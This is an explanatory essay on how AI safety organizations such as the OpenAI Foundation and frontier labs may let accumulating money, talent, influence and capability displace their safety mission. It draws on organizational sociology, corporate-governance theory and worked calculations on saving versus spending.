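# When resource accumulation displaces the mission in safety-focused organizations

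## What it means to accumulate first and do safety work later

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the AI company OpenAI, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The comparison is too harsh on the Foundation, which started 2025 with about $14 million and became wealthy only in late October, when OpenAI completed its legal restructuring. Its giving has grown since. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (December 2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The full $1 billion is still only about 0.6% of what the Foundation held.

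AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. Some organizations that took up this work first gather money, staff, influence or technical capability, intending to use it for safety later. This plan is not unusual in itself, since universities and disaster-relief funds also save. The concern is that accumulating resources will displace the safety work. Outsiders will have trouble noticing if it does, because an organization that will always find a reason to wait can publish much the same accounts as one that is waiting for the right moment.

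The dispute centers on two frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents its work on powerful models as a way to make AI safe.

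### Accumulation, conversion and direct safety work

Accumulation means building up money, staff, influence or technical capability with the stated aim of using it for the mission later. A company that builds up profits for its shareholders doesn't count, because it hasn't promised to use them for anything else. OpenAI has made such a promise. Its charter anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", a line the economist Luigi Zingales read out in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode on the company.

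Conversion means using those resources for the mission. For a safety organization, that means direct safety work: research, testing, policy work or restraint that itself lowers the risk from AI. Work that only increases the organization's capacity to do these things does not count, even if it is sensible.

| Resource | Accumulation | Conversion into direct safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A charity holds shares and lets them grow | It sells some and pays outside researchers to test AI models for dangerous behavior |
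| Talent | A lab hires strong researchers and has them build products | It moves them to research on detecting deception by AI models |
| Influence | A policy group spends years getting on good terms with officials and executives | It uses that standing to press for a law some of them dislike |
| Technical capability | A lab trains a model as strong as its rivals' models | It uses the model to look for holes in safety methods, or holds back a release it judges too dangerous |

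Some of these resources last better than others. Money lasts, and anyone with access to the accounts can count it. Researchers leave, or come to like the work they took on temporarily. Influence is the easiest to put off using forever, because using it may use it up. A group that speaks out against a minister may not get the next meeting, so it always has a respectable reason to keep putting off criticism.

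Organizations are supposed to recruit talent to serve their mission, but they can also use the mission to recruit talent. Rose Chan Loui, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Chicago Booth Review that OpenAI originally chose to be a nonprofit in order to recruit, since researchers who worried about AI would take lower pay to work there. If so, that need not be sinister, but it does mean that an organization can have a practical use for its mission whether or not it ever acts on it.

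### Why capability is the hard case

A charity that never spends its savings has wasted the money, but a lab that builds a dangerous capability and never uses it for safety may have left the world worse off than if the lab had not existed. People can misuse or steal a powerful model, and rivals can learn from it or hurry to match it. The lab's later safety work has to make up for the harm done by building the capability before the plan does any net good.

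A line of arithmetic makes the condition plain. Let *a* be the risk that building the capability adds, *b* the risk that using it for safety would later remove, and *p* the chance that the later use really happens. On average the plan lowers risk only if *p* × *b* is greater than *a*, which is to say if *p* is greater than *a*/*b*. If building adds two units of risk and the later safety work would remove five, conversion has to be more than 40% likely. For a portfolio of government bonds *a* is close to zero, and even a doubtful promise to spend the money later adds no danger in the meantime. (It still costs whatever good the money could have done at once.)

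Nobody can measure *a* or *b*, and much of the disagreement about frontier labs is about *a*. In the same Chicago Booth Review episode, the journalist Bethany McLean argued that *a* is small because others were already building AGI. If OpenAI disappeared, McLean said, it "would be a blip", and by restructuring it could at least keep some influence over how things went. Zingales replied that under OpenAI's charter, as he reads it, the company should join forces with another group that looks likely to build AGI first. Chan Loui cited a remark attributed to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that the company's purpose might at some point require shutting it down.

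McLean's argument is strong for any one lab, but every lab can make it. If they all do, each will count its own contribution to the race as negligible while the race goes on. McLean also assumes that a leading lab does not speed up the labs behind it, which critics of the argument would dispute.

Capability is also hard to classify, because the same act can count as accumulation or as safety work. A lab that trains a stronger model may call it a product, a stock of capability for later, or safety research on the kind of system that most needs study, and all three can be true at once. Money can be tied to capability as well. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so it grows when investors expect the company's models to succeed. A charity in that position does not have the near-zero *a* of a bond portfolio.

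### Saving, drift and displacement

A charity with $1 billion might have good reason to spend only $5 million a year on safety research and save the rest. The research it wants to fund may need AI systems that do not exist yet, or its managers may expect to know in five years which work is worth paying for. Saving for either reason is justified, though it looks like hoarding while it lasts.

The charity might instead be undergoing mission drift, in which an organization's activity gradually moves away from its stated purpose for any reason. A big donor may prefer education to safety research, new managers may bring new interests, or a court ruling may bar the old work. Eldar and Orberg, legal scholars who study businesses under nonprofit control, are concerned with drift caused by outside investors.

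Or the managers may have come to want the $1 billion for its own sake. Goal displacement occurs when an organization starts to pursue a means to its goal as the goal itself. In *Organizations*, Blau, Perrow and colleagues credit the concept to the sociologist Robert Merton, who had in mind officials who came to treat following the rules as the purpose of their job.

Drift is a change in what an organization does, while displacement is a change in why it does it. Displacement often produces drift, but either can occur alone. A charity that openly switches from safety to education after its board debates the change has drifted without displacement. If a charity saved money in 2020 to fund later research, but saves it in 2026 because a large fund is pleasant to run, displacement has occurred without drift. This would not show in a single year's accounts, only when the time came to spend the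 money.

Critics usually accuse OpenAI of letting the means displace the mission. In April 2025, a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose an earlier restructuring plan. Their letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), distinguishes the means from the end: OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". The mission is that AGI should benefit humanity, and the signatories believed that a plan that helped OpenAI build AGI could still threaten that mission. OpenAI's leaders replied, in effect, that the mission requires building AGI. Both positions are consistent with OpenAI raising a great deal of money and building powerful models, so the fact that it does both can't show which position is right.

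### Four signs that an outsider can check

Before 1970, US law forbade charities to accumulate income "unreasonably". *Minimum Distribution Requirements*, a chapter in a guide to the tax rules for charities, describes this prohibition as vague and unenforceable. Such a rule is hard to enforce because any manager can give a reason for waiting. An outsider can judge better from four things on the record: whether the organization stated its conditions for spending in advance, whether it changes those conditions after meeting them, whether its spending rises with its assets, and whether its leaders benefit from keeping assets unspent.

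A condition for spending can be a date, a sum or an event, as long as an outsider could tell whether it had been met. "When the time is right" does not qualify. US tax law has a good example, with both a purpose and a deadline. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that would otherwise have to spend its money may set it aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months.

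The OpenAI Foundation's promises vary by this test. Its initial $25 billion pledge names two fields, health and "AI resilience", but OpenAI declined to give a timeline, according to *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026). The Foundation later committed, in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, so anyone can check in 2027 whether it kept that promise. When Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), he wrote that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", which sets a deadline for getting the money but not for using it.

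Moving a condition after meeting it is the most telling of the four signs. Suppose a charity says it will begin large grants when it has $1 billion, reaches $1 billion, and then decides that it needs $5 billion. There may be a good reason, such as a steep rise in the cost of the research, and one such change proves little. But over time, honest revisions should sometimes bring the spending forward. If every revision favors waiting, the organization has probably stopped treating the condition as binding. The same test applies to promises of restraint, such as when a lab promises to stop at a certain level of danger and then raises that level on reaching it.

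Spending that fails to rise with assets is easier to measure, but also easier to misread. The usual measure is the payout rate, the share of a charity's assets that it spends on its purpose in a year. If a fund grows from $1 billion to $10 billion and spends $20 million a year throughout, the rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and its managers should explain why. There may be a good reason. A fund that saves for an emergency will have a low rate until the emergency. A charity's wealth may also exist largely on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy noted of the OpenAI Foundation's, and a charity cannot make grants with shares it has no way to sell. Payout rates over several years are therefore much more informative than the rate for a single year.

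For talent and capability, the nearest equivalents are the share of staff who do direct safety work and the share of computing power that goes to it. These figures depend more on judgment, because a lab has some freedom in what it counts as safety work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, and it certainly makes the model easier to sell.

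Leaders can benefit personally from holding on to resources. Their pay may rise with the size of the organization, or they may own part of it, and often they enjoy the status that comes with a large fund or a famous lab. Economists call it an agency problem when managers use resources for their own ends because the people they act for cannot monitor or correct them. A charity whose beneficiaries are "all of humanity" is badly exposed to this problem because humanity as a whole cannot oversee its leaders.

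In January 2026, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who would decide whether to sell OpenAI shares to fund grants are therefore also responsible for the company. Taylor has defended the overlap by saying that the company's success makes the nonprofit's stake worth more. That is a reason to let the stake grow, but it doesn't settle when to spend it. Still, a motive is weaker evidence than conduct. Hospital directors earn more at bigger hospitals, for example, and those hospitals still treat patients. When leaders gain from accumulation, outsiders have a reason to look more closely, especially if conditions have also changed or spending has stayed flat.

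### The legal forms

An organization's legal form determines how much the law requires of it on each of these points. A nonprofit has no owners or shareholders, so nobody may take its surplus as profit. It may still earn money, save it and own companies.

US tax law presumes that a charitable nonprofit is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. A private foundation typically has a family or small group in control and gets much of its support from a few sources and from investment income, according to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*. Because private foundations are less open to public scrutiny, the law restricts them more and generally requires them to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*.

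A public charity has no such minimum. Public charities include churches, schools, hospitals and what the IRS describes as organizations that actively raise money from many sources. The OpenAI Foundation is also a public charity, despite its name, and Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how it continues to qualify. Eldar and Orberg find the American rules lopsided because they strictly limit private foundations but let other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against outside investors.

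A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against investors' returns. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Gad Weiss treats them as leading examples of companies that divide control and profits in ways meant to put the public interest first. But the unusual part of each structure is an additional body with power over the company, a nonprofit parent at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. The corporate form alone may not constrain a company much. Chan Loui answered "It's good PR" when McLean asked what such a company's purpose means if it is only an aspiration.

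## Theories of why a means becomes the goal

The law gives the people who run a safety organization wide discretion over its resources, so the pressures on them matter. Sociologists have studied such pressures since before the First World War, mostly in political parties, unions and government agencies, and economists later studied them in companies. They disagree about where the pressure comes from, and the remedy depends on who is right. For example, paying leaders less might help if they cling to the organization for their income, but it would not reduce the pressure from a supplier who can cut the organization off.

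### Leaders who depend on the organization

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, belonged to the Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907. The SPD was the world's first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). It stood for equality and radical change, but a small group of cautious officials came to run it, and Michels tried to explain why in *Political Parties* (1911).

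In *Oligarchy*, a long extract from the book, Michels starts with the problem of size. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall or settle every dispute together, so they appoint delegates. At first the members control them closely. Italian farm workers once made their negotiators carry a written authority signed by every member. But the work becomes harder, the delegates become paid experts, and soon nobody else knows how to do the job. The leaders then learn that they can get their way by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's parliament resigned after falling out with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

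The leaders also come to need the organization. Of the 141 students at the SPD's training school in 1910–11, 40 had to go back to manual labor, and Michels noticed that students who failed to get a post tended to resent the party. Those who got one depended on the party for their careers. In *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, Tolbert and Hiatt trace goal displacement to this dependence, because leaders whose incomes depend on the organization's survival avoid anything that might lead the state to shut it down.

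Blau and colleagues give a version that does not depend on anyone being selfish. Leaders believe only a strong organization can carry out the radical program, so they protect the organization first and give up parts of the program to placate powerful opponents. Their reasoning is uncomfortably close to the case for accumulating resources first and doing safety work later. If Michels was right, leaders can follow that plan sincerely and still never get to the safety work.

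Michels also thought that a "fuller" treasury weakens members' control over their leaders, as do a larger membership and a more widely read press.

Only part of Michels's theory applies to AI safety. A frontier lab was never a democracy, so it has no rank and file from whom leaders could take power. But staff do depend on the organization, and the theory predicts that they will resist any step that endangers it, such as closing a product line or criticizing its main backer. It also predicts that they will resist harder as the payroll grows. The theory is less useful for predicting whether a rich charity will spend its money, because a charity with $1 billion can pay for a lot of safety research without putting anyone's job at risk.

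The evidence supports little more than a tendency, although Michels called his conclusion a law. He had personal reasons for pessimism. His party membership had kept him out of German universities, and he later supported Mussolini. One exception to his law is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that had two lasting rival parties and regularly voted its officers out. Tolbert and Hiatt list several possible reasons, including that officers earned little more than working printers and so lost little by leaving office. They add that nobody can tell how much each reason mattered. Jacobin, though critical of Michels, agrees that large parties tend to fall under the control of paid officials.

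The March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money for polio research, is harder to interpret. When a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the charity had full-time staff, long leases and a network of trained volunteers. It then took up birth defects rather than close, though this was a much broader problem that it was less likely to solve. This looks like survival for its own sake, but the charity had already done what it promised, and closing would have wasted the experience of thousands of volunteers.

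### Rules, allies and goals that nobody can count

Displacement can also happen when no one's job is at risk. In Robert Merton's 1940 account, managers want officials to be consistent and impartial, so they reward them for following rules. The officials come to treat the rules as ends and keep applying them after circumstances have changed and they no longer help. In a lab, staff might keep running a fixed set of safety tests because the policy lists them, long after the models have become too advanced for the tests. A charity that sensibly decides to hold three years' spending in reserve might later defend the three-year figure without remembering what the reserve was meant to protect against.

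In a 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, Philip Selznick found a different way a means can become the goal. The US government set up the agency in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. It faced hostile local interests, so it brought some of its opponents into its leadership. This won it support but also gave those opponents influence over its decisions, and Blau and colleagues report that the arrangement led to fundamental changes in its policies.

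A policy group that accumulates influence runs the same risk. Suppose it puts an executive from an AI company on its advisory board. The executive can get the group's staff into meetings, but can also object to a report before it comes out. On Selznick's account, the group's positions should move toward those of the people it has brought in, and furthest on the issues those people care about most. The group may never notice that it has traded its positions for access, because each concession will have seemed necessary to keep that access.

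Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked the problem to intangible goals, which are hard to define or measure. Staff who cannot tell whether they are getting closer to such a goal still have to report to donors and decide whom to promote. They use what they can count, and over time people start working to increase those numbers.

"Reducing AI risk" is a very intangible goal. A polio charity could watch the number of cases fall, and it knew when there was a vaccine, but nobody can count the AI disasters that a safety organization prevented. The organization can measure its funds, headcount and computing cluster exactly, and all three can grow every year. A director can show the board that the staff has doubled, but may have nothing to show for quietly persuading a lab to drop a dangerous project, especially if the lab would prefer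 not to discuss it.

Counting safety work, such as the number of models tested or papers published, would be better than counting money. But these are still means, and a lab can run a hundred easy tests more cheaply than one difficult one. An intangible goal also makes the organization harder to criticize, because even if it can't show that it has lowered the risk, outsiders can't easily show that it has failed.

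### Suppliers of what the organization needs

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the standard statement of resource dependence theory, explains how an organization's need for outside resources shapes its behavior. An organization depends most on a supplier when the resource is vital, the supplier is free to withhold it, and there is nowhere else to get it. Managers have to pay attention to what such a supplier wants, and their decisions gradually come to suit the supplier, even though they may still believe in the mission.

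For a frontier lab, the vital resources are skilled researchers and computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's work would be practically paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Much of Microsoft's investment was believed to consist of computing credits rather than cash. When a lab depends on a supplier in this way, the supplier keeps some control over the resources the lab has accumulated.

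Resource dependence theory also supplies a good argument for saving. A charity with $100 million in government bonds can risk annoying any one donor in a way that a charity living from grant to grant can't. The theory predicts drift when the resources keep coming from someone with an interest in how the organization uses them, and more independence when the organization already holds them with no conditions attached. A safety group living on annual gifts from AI companies should therefore be at greater risk of drift than one with an old endowment, even if the endowed group seems more intent on accumulating money.

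### The takeover argument

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) explain how investors might push a company away from its commitments, a process they call amoral drift. Their argument holds even when most of the shareholders have a conscience.

They imagine a company that can act in a "clean" or a "dirty" way. If their example is scaled up to a company with a million shares, acting clean earns a profit of $100 a share, while acting dirty earns $150 a share but does $60 a share of damage to other people. Society is better off if the company is clean, because the dirty profit minus the damage is only $90 a share. For an AI company, the dirty choice might be to release a model before finishing its safety tests.

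In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder gives the damage a weight, λ, between 0 (doesn't care) and 1 (cares as much as about their own money). A shareholder votes for the clean option if λ is greater than the extra profit divided by the damage, here 50/60, or about 0.83. If most shareholders had a λ of 0.9, they would vote to keep the company clean.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share. The bidder will buy whatever people sell, even if too few sell to give the bidder control. The bidder also announces that, after winning control, they will force the remaining shareholders out at $110. A single shareholder faces these payoffs:

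| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the share | $120, and can buy the share back for $100 | $120 |
| Keeps the share | A share worth $100 | $110 |

Selling pays better in both columns. The shareholder's conscience barely affects the decision, because one small holding will almost certainly not determine the outcome. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, the $60 of damage, weighted at 0.9, counts for about half a cent. So nearly everyone sells, and the bidder makes the company dirty and earns $30 a share. A board that expects this may make the company dirty itself to keep its job.

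Anyone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 a share for a business that would then be worth $100, so such a buyer is unlikely to appear. Hart and Zingales assume that people mind harm only when they feel responsible for it, and that they will avoid becoming responsible if they can. In one experiment they cite, between 10% and 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser was coming. If some rich people would gladly pay to prevent harm they had no part in causing, the imbalance between buyers who make companies dirty and buyers who clean them up would be smaller.

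Hart and Zingales concede that this kind of takeover now rarely happens in the United States. Court rulings in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, have made it difficult to offer a much lower price to shareholders who hold out. Companies have also adopted "poison pills", defenses that effectively force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders weigh their ethical concerns when they vote. Hart and Zingales think the remaining drift comes mostly from directors who wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price. This effect is much weaker than the one in their model, and correct legal advice should reduce it.

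More recent investor behavior also counts against a steady slide. Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a sharp rise in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes in ways likely to lower market value. This fits the voting part of their model, but it means shareholders can push in either direction.

Hart and Zingales are not confident in the ways a founder can protect a company's mission. A founder can write the mission into the company's charter, as a public benefit corporation does, but judges rarely second-guess directors, and Hart and Zingales expect a suit over a neglected mission to be even harder to win. A founder can also appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. This works well in charitable foundations, where most decisions are about who gets the money. In a company it also protects incompetent managers,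 and that harm can outweigh the benefit.

They also find, less expectedly, that competition may make it easier for a shareholder with a conscience to vote for clean methods. If rivals' dirty methods push prices so low that a clean company would have to close, its owners have little profit left to lose by closing. But their analysis leaves out what the managers and staff would lose, which is where Michels would have started. They admit that this loss could make survival the main concern.

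Hart and Zingales also ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, but say that a full answer is beyond their paper. If a company with one rival chooses the clean option and loses the market, the rival may do more damage than the company would have done. Bethany McLean makes this kind of argument when she defends OpenAI on the grounds that others were already building AGI.

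### Staff and suppliers who hold shares

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their boards from investors, though both were private companies at the time and had no scattered shareholders for a bidder to buy out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they should have guarded instead against "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in the company's future profits and whom it can't do without.

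The argument combines resource dependence with Hart and Zingales. An AI startup doesn't have enough cash to pay for researchers and computing power, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business with such uncertain prospects, so it pays partly in shares. Researchers and computing suppliers who hold shares gain a great deal if the company does very well, which makes them keener on risky, profitable choices than they would be if paid a fixed amount. They can also halt the company by leaving or switching off the servers, whereas an ordinary shareholder can only sell, so even a board that answers to no investor has to consider what they want.

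OpenAI employees had large sums at stake. In February 2024 the company arranged for them to sell shares at a price that valued it at $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion of the year before. The chapter suggests, as speculation, that financial pressure of this kind explains why OpenAI's board had to take Altman back after firing him in November 2023.

The theory that researchers who own shares will push a lab toward profit is plausible about who has leverage but less convincing about how they will use it. Researchers who threaten to resign may be protecting their shares, or they may trust the chief executive and think the board has made a mistake. They could also threaten to resign over an unsafe release. Their leverage comes from being hard to replace, so they would have it even if they were paid only a salary. Shares only add a profit motive, and people who joined a lab because they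 feared AI may have other motives.

One remedy in the chapter is to pay staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. This again runs into the problem of intangible goals, because safety is hard to measure and whoever measures it would control people's pay. Timing is also a problem, because a researcher whose shares arrive after three years won't be much moved by a danger that may appear in twenty. Another proposal is to pay staff in cash borrowed from investors who accept that the company need not repay them if it meets its social goals. But few investors want to lend on those terms, and AI companies need a lot of money.

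### Why the outcome is not fixed

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied to Michels in a 1966 article on social movement organizations (reprinted in Zald, 1987). They accepted that such organizations often become more conservative and more concerned with maintaining themselves, but denied that any iron law made them do so. The article grew out of a 1963 graduate seminar. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald (2012) recall that the class discussed how an organization might also vanish, split, merge, or become more radical or more internally democratic.

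Several conditions Zald and Ash named apply to safety organizations. An organization that demands strong commitment from its members keeps to its goals better than one that accepts anyone. An organization with a specific goal is more likely to close after reaching it than one with a broad goal. The path Michels described is most likely in a movement that is becalmed, neither winning nor losing, because members lose interest and leaders stay for what the job gives them. If the leaders are more radical than the members, rule by a few makes the organization more radical, because apathetic members leave the leaders free to act.

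The factors on this list point in different directions for AI safety organizations. Few would call the field becalmed. A small group of convinced founders with firm control might keep an organization to its mission better than a staff vote would, contrary to what a reader of Michels would expect. But a lab that grows from fifty believers to several thousand employees must hire many people who mainly want a good job, and "benefiting humanity" is too broad a goal ever to be finished. Zald and Ash would expect such a lab to last and to face more pressure to change its goals as it grows.

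### What would count against each theory

Every theory here can explain why a lab raises billions and keeps postponing its safety work. If the lab then spends heavily on safety, a follower of Michels can say that its leaders were seeking public approval, and a follower of Selznick can point to some ally who wanted the money. Because such explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known, a theory is useful as evidence only if it rules out some outcomes beforehand.

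| Theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Michels: leaders protect the organization | Leaders with a lot to lose shut down a large part of it, or risk its survival, because the mission requires it |
| Merton: rules become ends | Staff regularly drop rules and targets that have stopped being useful, without outside pressure |
| Selznick: allies change the policy | A group gives opponents a share in its leadership and goes on taking positions that they dislike |
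| Warner and Havens: intangible goals give way | Organizations with vague goals keep to them as well as equally rich ones whose results anyone can count |
| Resource dependence | Organizations defy their main supplier on things the supplier cares about, with no replacement lined up |
| Amoral drift | Companies with scattered public shareholders keep costly commitments as long as privately held ones do |
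| Superstakeholders | Staff with large shareholdings press for safety at the expense of profit as often as salaried staff do |

One such case would refute an iron law but not a tendency. Testing a tendency requires studying many organizations, including some that had the same opportunities to drift and did not. The classic studies weren't designed for that. Michels wrote about a party that had already disappointed him, and Selznick about an agency that had already made its bargain. Even the printers' union attracted researchers because it was an exception. None of this work measures how often organizations that accumulate resources first later do what they promised, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular lab's chance of doing so is closer to 20% or 80%.

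## When saving for later is the right choice: a worked calculation

A manager who doesn't want a bigger fund can still have good reason to spend nothing this year. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, worked out the fullest version of the argument. Patient philanthropists invest their money, possibly for centuries, and give it away when it can do the most good. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded that on standard assumptions they "should invest most of their resources in most circumstances".

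### The case for waiting

Investment returns are the simplest part of the argument. In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell pointed out that American shares had returned over 7% a year after inflation for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, objected that people usually take such figures from stock markets that survived and ignore countries like Russia, where investors lost everything. Trammell agreed and uses lower returns in his own calculations.

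A larger fund is no help if doing good gets more expensive at the same rate. Trammell (2018) wrote in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* that, for a donor who expects to learn nothing by waiting, the decision depends only on whether investments grow faster than the cost of a unit of good. He expects them to, because most people are impatient. Suppose the cost of making someone equally well off rises 4% a year. People who would rather be well off now will only lend at a higher rate, say 6%, so a donor who doesn't mind waiting can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting.

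Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks why the donor has to do the investing. Someone with $10 billion could give it to poor people now and let them buy the shares. Trammell had an answer to this in the 2020 interview: people who become richer spend most of the extra money, so it grows faster if the donor keeps it. (They may have good reasons for spending it.)

The argument from impatience also applies better to gifts to the poor than to AI safety. A safety charity mostly buys the time of skilled researchers. Trammell conceded to his other interviewer, Howie Lempel, that a donor who needs a particular kind of worker should hire now if wages for that work are rising faster than the donor's investments. Frontier labs want to hire the same researchers, so researchers' pay could easily rise that fast.

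Learning is a better reason for a safety organization to wait. Two centuries ago a donor couldn't have known to buy bed nets against malaria, and today's safety researchers may be in a similar position with AI systems that don't exist yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an October 2026 paper, models this choice for an AI developer that can pause once, for a fixed time, to do extra safety research. In one case the pause lasts 12 months and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Pausing late gives researchers stronger models to work with and leaves their findings less time to go out of date, while pausing early lets the findings protect more of the models the developer builds. Which is better depends on how quickly the knowledge loses its value.

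An organization might also save in the hope of influencing important decisions later. That influence would depend on its size relative to everyone else. If a fund grows two percentage points faster than the world economy, its share of world wealth rises about 52-fold in 200 years, but by only 10% in five. Ordinary investments are therefore a slow way to gain influence over AI. A stake in a frontier lab might work much faster, and Anthropic's case for working at the frontier depends partly on the influence it expects to have there.

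Growth theory also gives a reason to expect more safety spending later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, another October 2026 paper, describes models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which a society divides its research between raising consumption and preventing deaths or disasters. If the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly, the society shifts toward safety as it gets richer. For a single charity, though, this can be a reason to spend sooner, because if others will spend heavily on safety in ten years, money is scarcer now and probably achieves more.

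Charities and foundations differ widely on whether to spend now or invest. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, MacAskill suspects some sort of bias, perhaps because people accept whatever they are used to. An organization that does the calculation at least has to state its assumptions.

### Three rates

Let *r* be the yearly return on the resources, *h* the chance each year that someone diverts them from the mission, and *d* the yearly fall in what a unit of them can achieve. Waiting a year pays if

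(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

A hypothetical safety charity has $100 million invested at an annual return of 7%. Each year there is a 5% chance that the money is diverted, and what each dollar achieves falls by 10%. After a year the fund has grown to $107 million, but the chance of diversion lowers its expected value to about $101.7 million. Because each dollar also achieves less, that is worth only as much as $91.5 million spent today. After five years the fund is worth about $64 million on the same basis.

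The 5% and 10% are illustrations. A value of 10% for *d* might be about right if other funders are taking up the best projects, or if governments will soon have written the rules that the charity hopes to influence. If the charity is learning quickly, *d* could be negative, meaning that a dollar spent later achieves more. But with *r* at 7% and *h* at 5%, saving is better only if *d* is below about 1.6%, so a fairly small loss of opportunities makes waiting a mistake.

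A stake in a successful AI company gives a very different result. If the stake doubles every year and the other rates stay the same, the product is 2 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 1.71. After five years, the $100 million is worth about $1.46 billion of spending today. Waiting would be better than spending now even if the yearly chance of diversion were as high as 44%. It is easy to see why someone who holds lab equity for a charitable purpose would rather not sell.

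A stake's past growth is a poor guide to *r*, the return the holder expects next year, because the current price already includes the growth that everyone expects. A charity that assumes its shares will double again is betting that it knows more about the company than the people offering to buy them. It might know more if its directors also run the company, but those directors have other reasons to be optimistic.

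### Estimates of drift

The best-known figures for *h* come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) covers 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. Of the 16 most committed, who gave about half their income or an equivalent effort, 9 were still doing so five years later, as were 8 of the 22 who gave around 10%. Overall, 21 of the 38 had dropped away, or about 15% a year.

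A commenter on Savoie's post looked instead at the 17 people who started the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, and counted about 75% as still highly dedicated after six and a half years, a loss of a little over 4% a year. Two years later, another commenter thought nothing had changed. Others replied that one of the 17 no longer really identified with the movement, and that another, whose whereabouts had been unknown, had come back to work for it.

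Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, has data on more people. It reported in 2025 that 59.4% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year and about 30% did so five years on. Members don't have to record their gifts, so some who recorded nothing may still be giving, but the group's surveys found no real sign that most of them were. Its next report, the *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that members were dropping out faster than the group had estimated, while those who stayed gave more over time.

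Trammell's estimate for institutions was much lower, at 0.5% a year for drift and seizure combined. He based it on a "cursory look" at foundations and similar bodies from the past thousand years that had fairly clear values and were meant to last. Some of his cases are less reassuring. Medieval religious orders that began with vows of poverty often had palaces 200 years later. Reformers would then break away to live simply again, but the money stayed with the old order.

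The result depends on which of these figures is used. At 0.5% a year, a fund earning 7% should wait to spend as long as *d* is below about 6%. At 15%, it should spend now unless each dollar will achieve about 10% more every year.

None of these figures is a good value for *h* at a safety organization. Savoie's sample consists of people he stayed in touch with, which he thought made the result look too good. All except Trammell's are about individuals. A charity can replace an employee who loses interest and still keep its money, but it can also change its aims without losing any staff. Savoie didn't count someone as drifting if they switched from supporting AI safety research to malaria prevention, but for a safety organization that would be a complete diversion. One of his commenters also complained that he had mixed people whose values had changed with people who still cared but found it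 harder to act after moving to a new city or having children.

Savoie's practical advice doesn't depend much on the exact rate. He warned against spending years building general skills and connections in the hope of using them for good later, and preferred work that did some good along the way. He also recommended that donors who hadn't decided where to give put their money into an account that can only pay out to charity. An organization can lower *h* similarly by giving up some of its power to change its mind.

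### Adding a deadline

Trammell made an exception for AI. He said in 2020 that if systems powerful enough to transform society were coming within the next decade, donors had an important but temporary opportunity to spend now. Such systems might kill everyone or make everyone so rich that little need for charity remained, and savings would be useless in either case. He added that AI might instead make savings more valuable, by giving donors better ways to use them or by helping institutions stick to their purposes.

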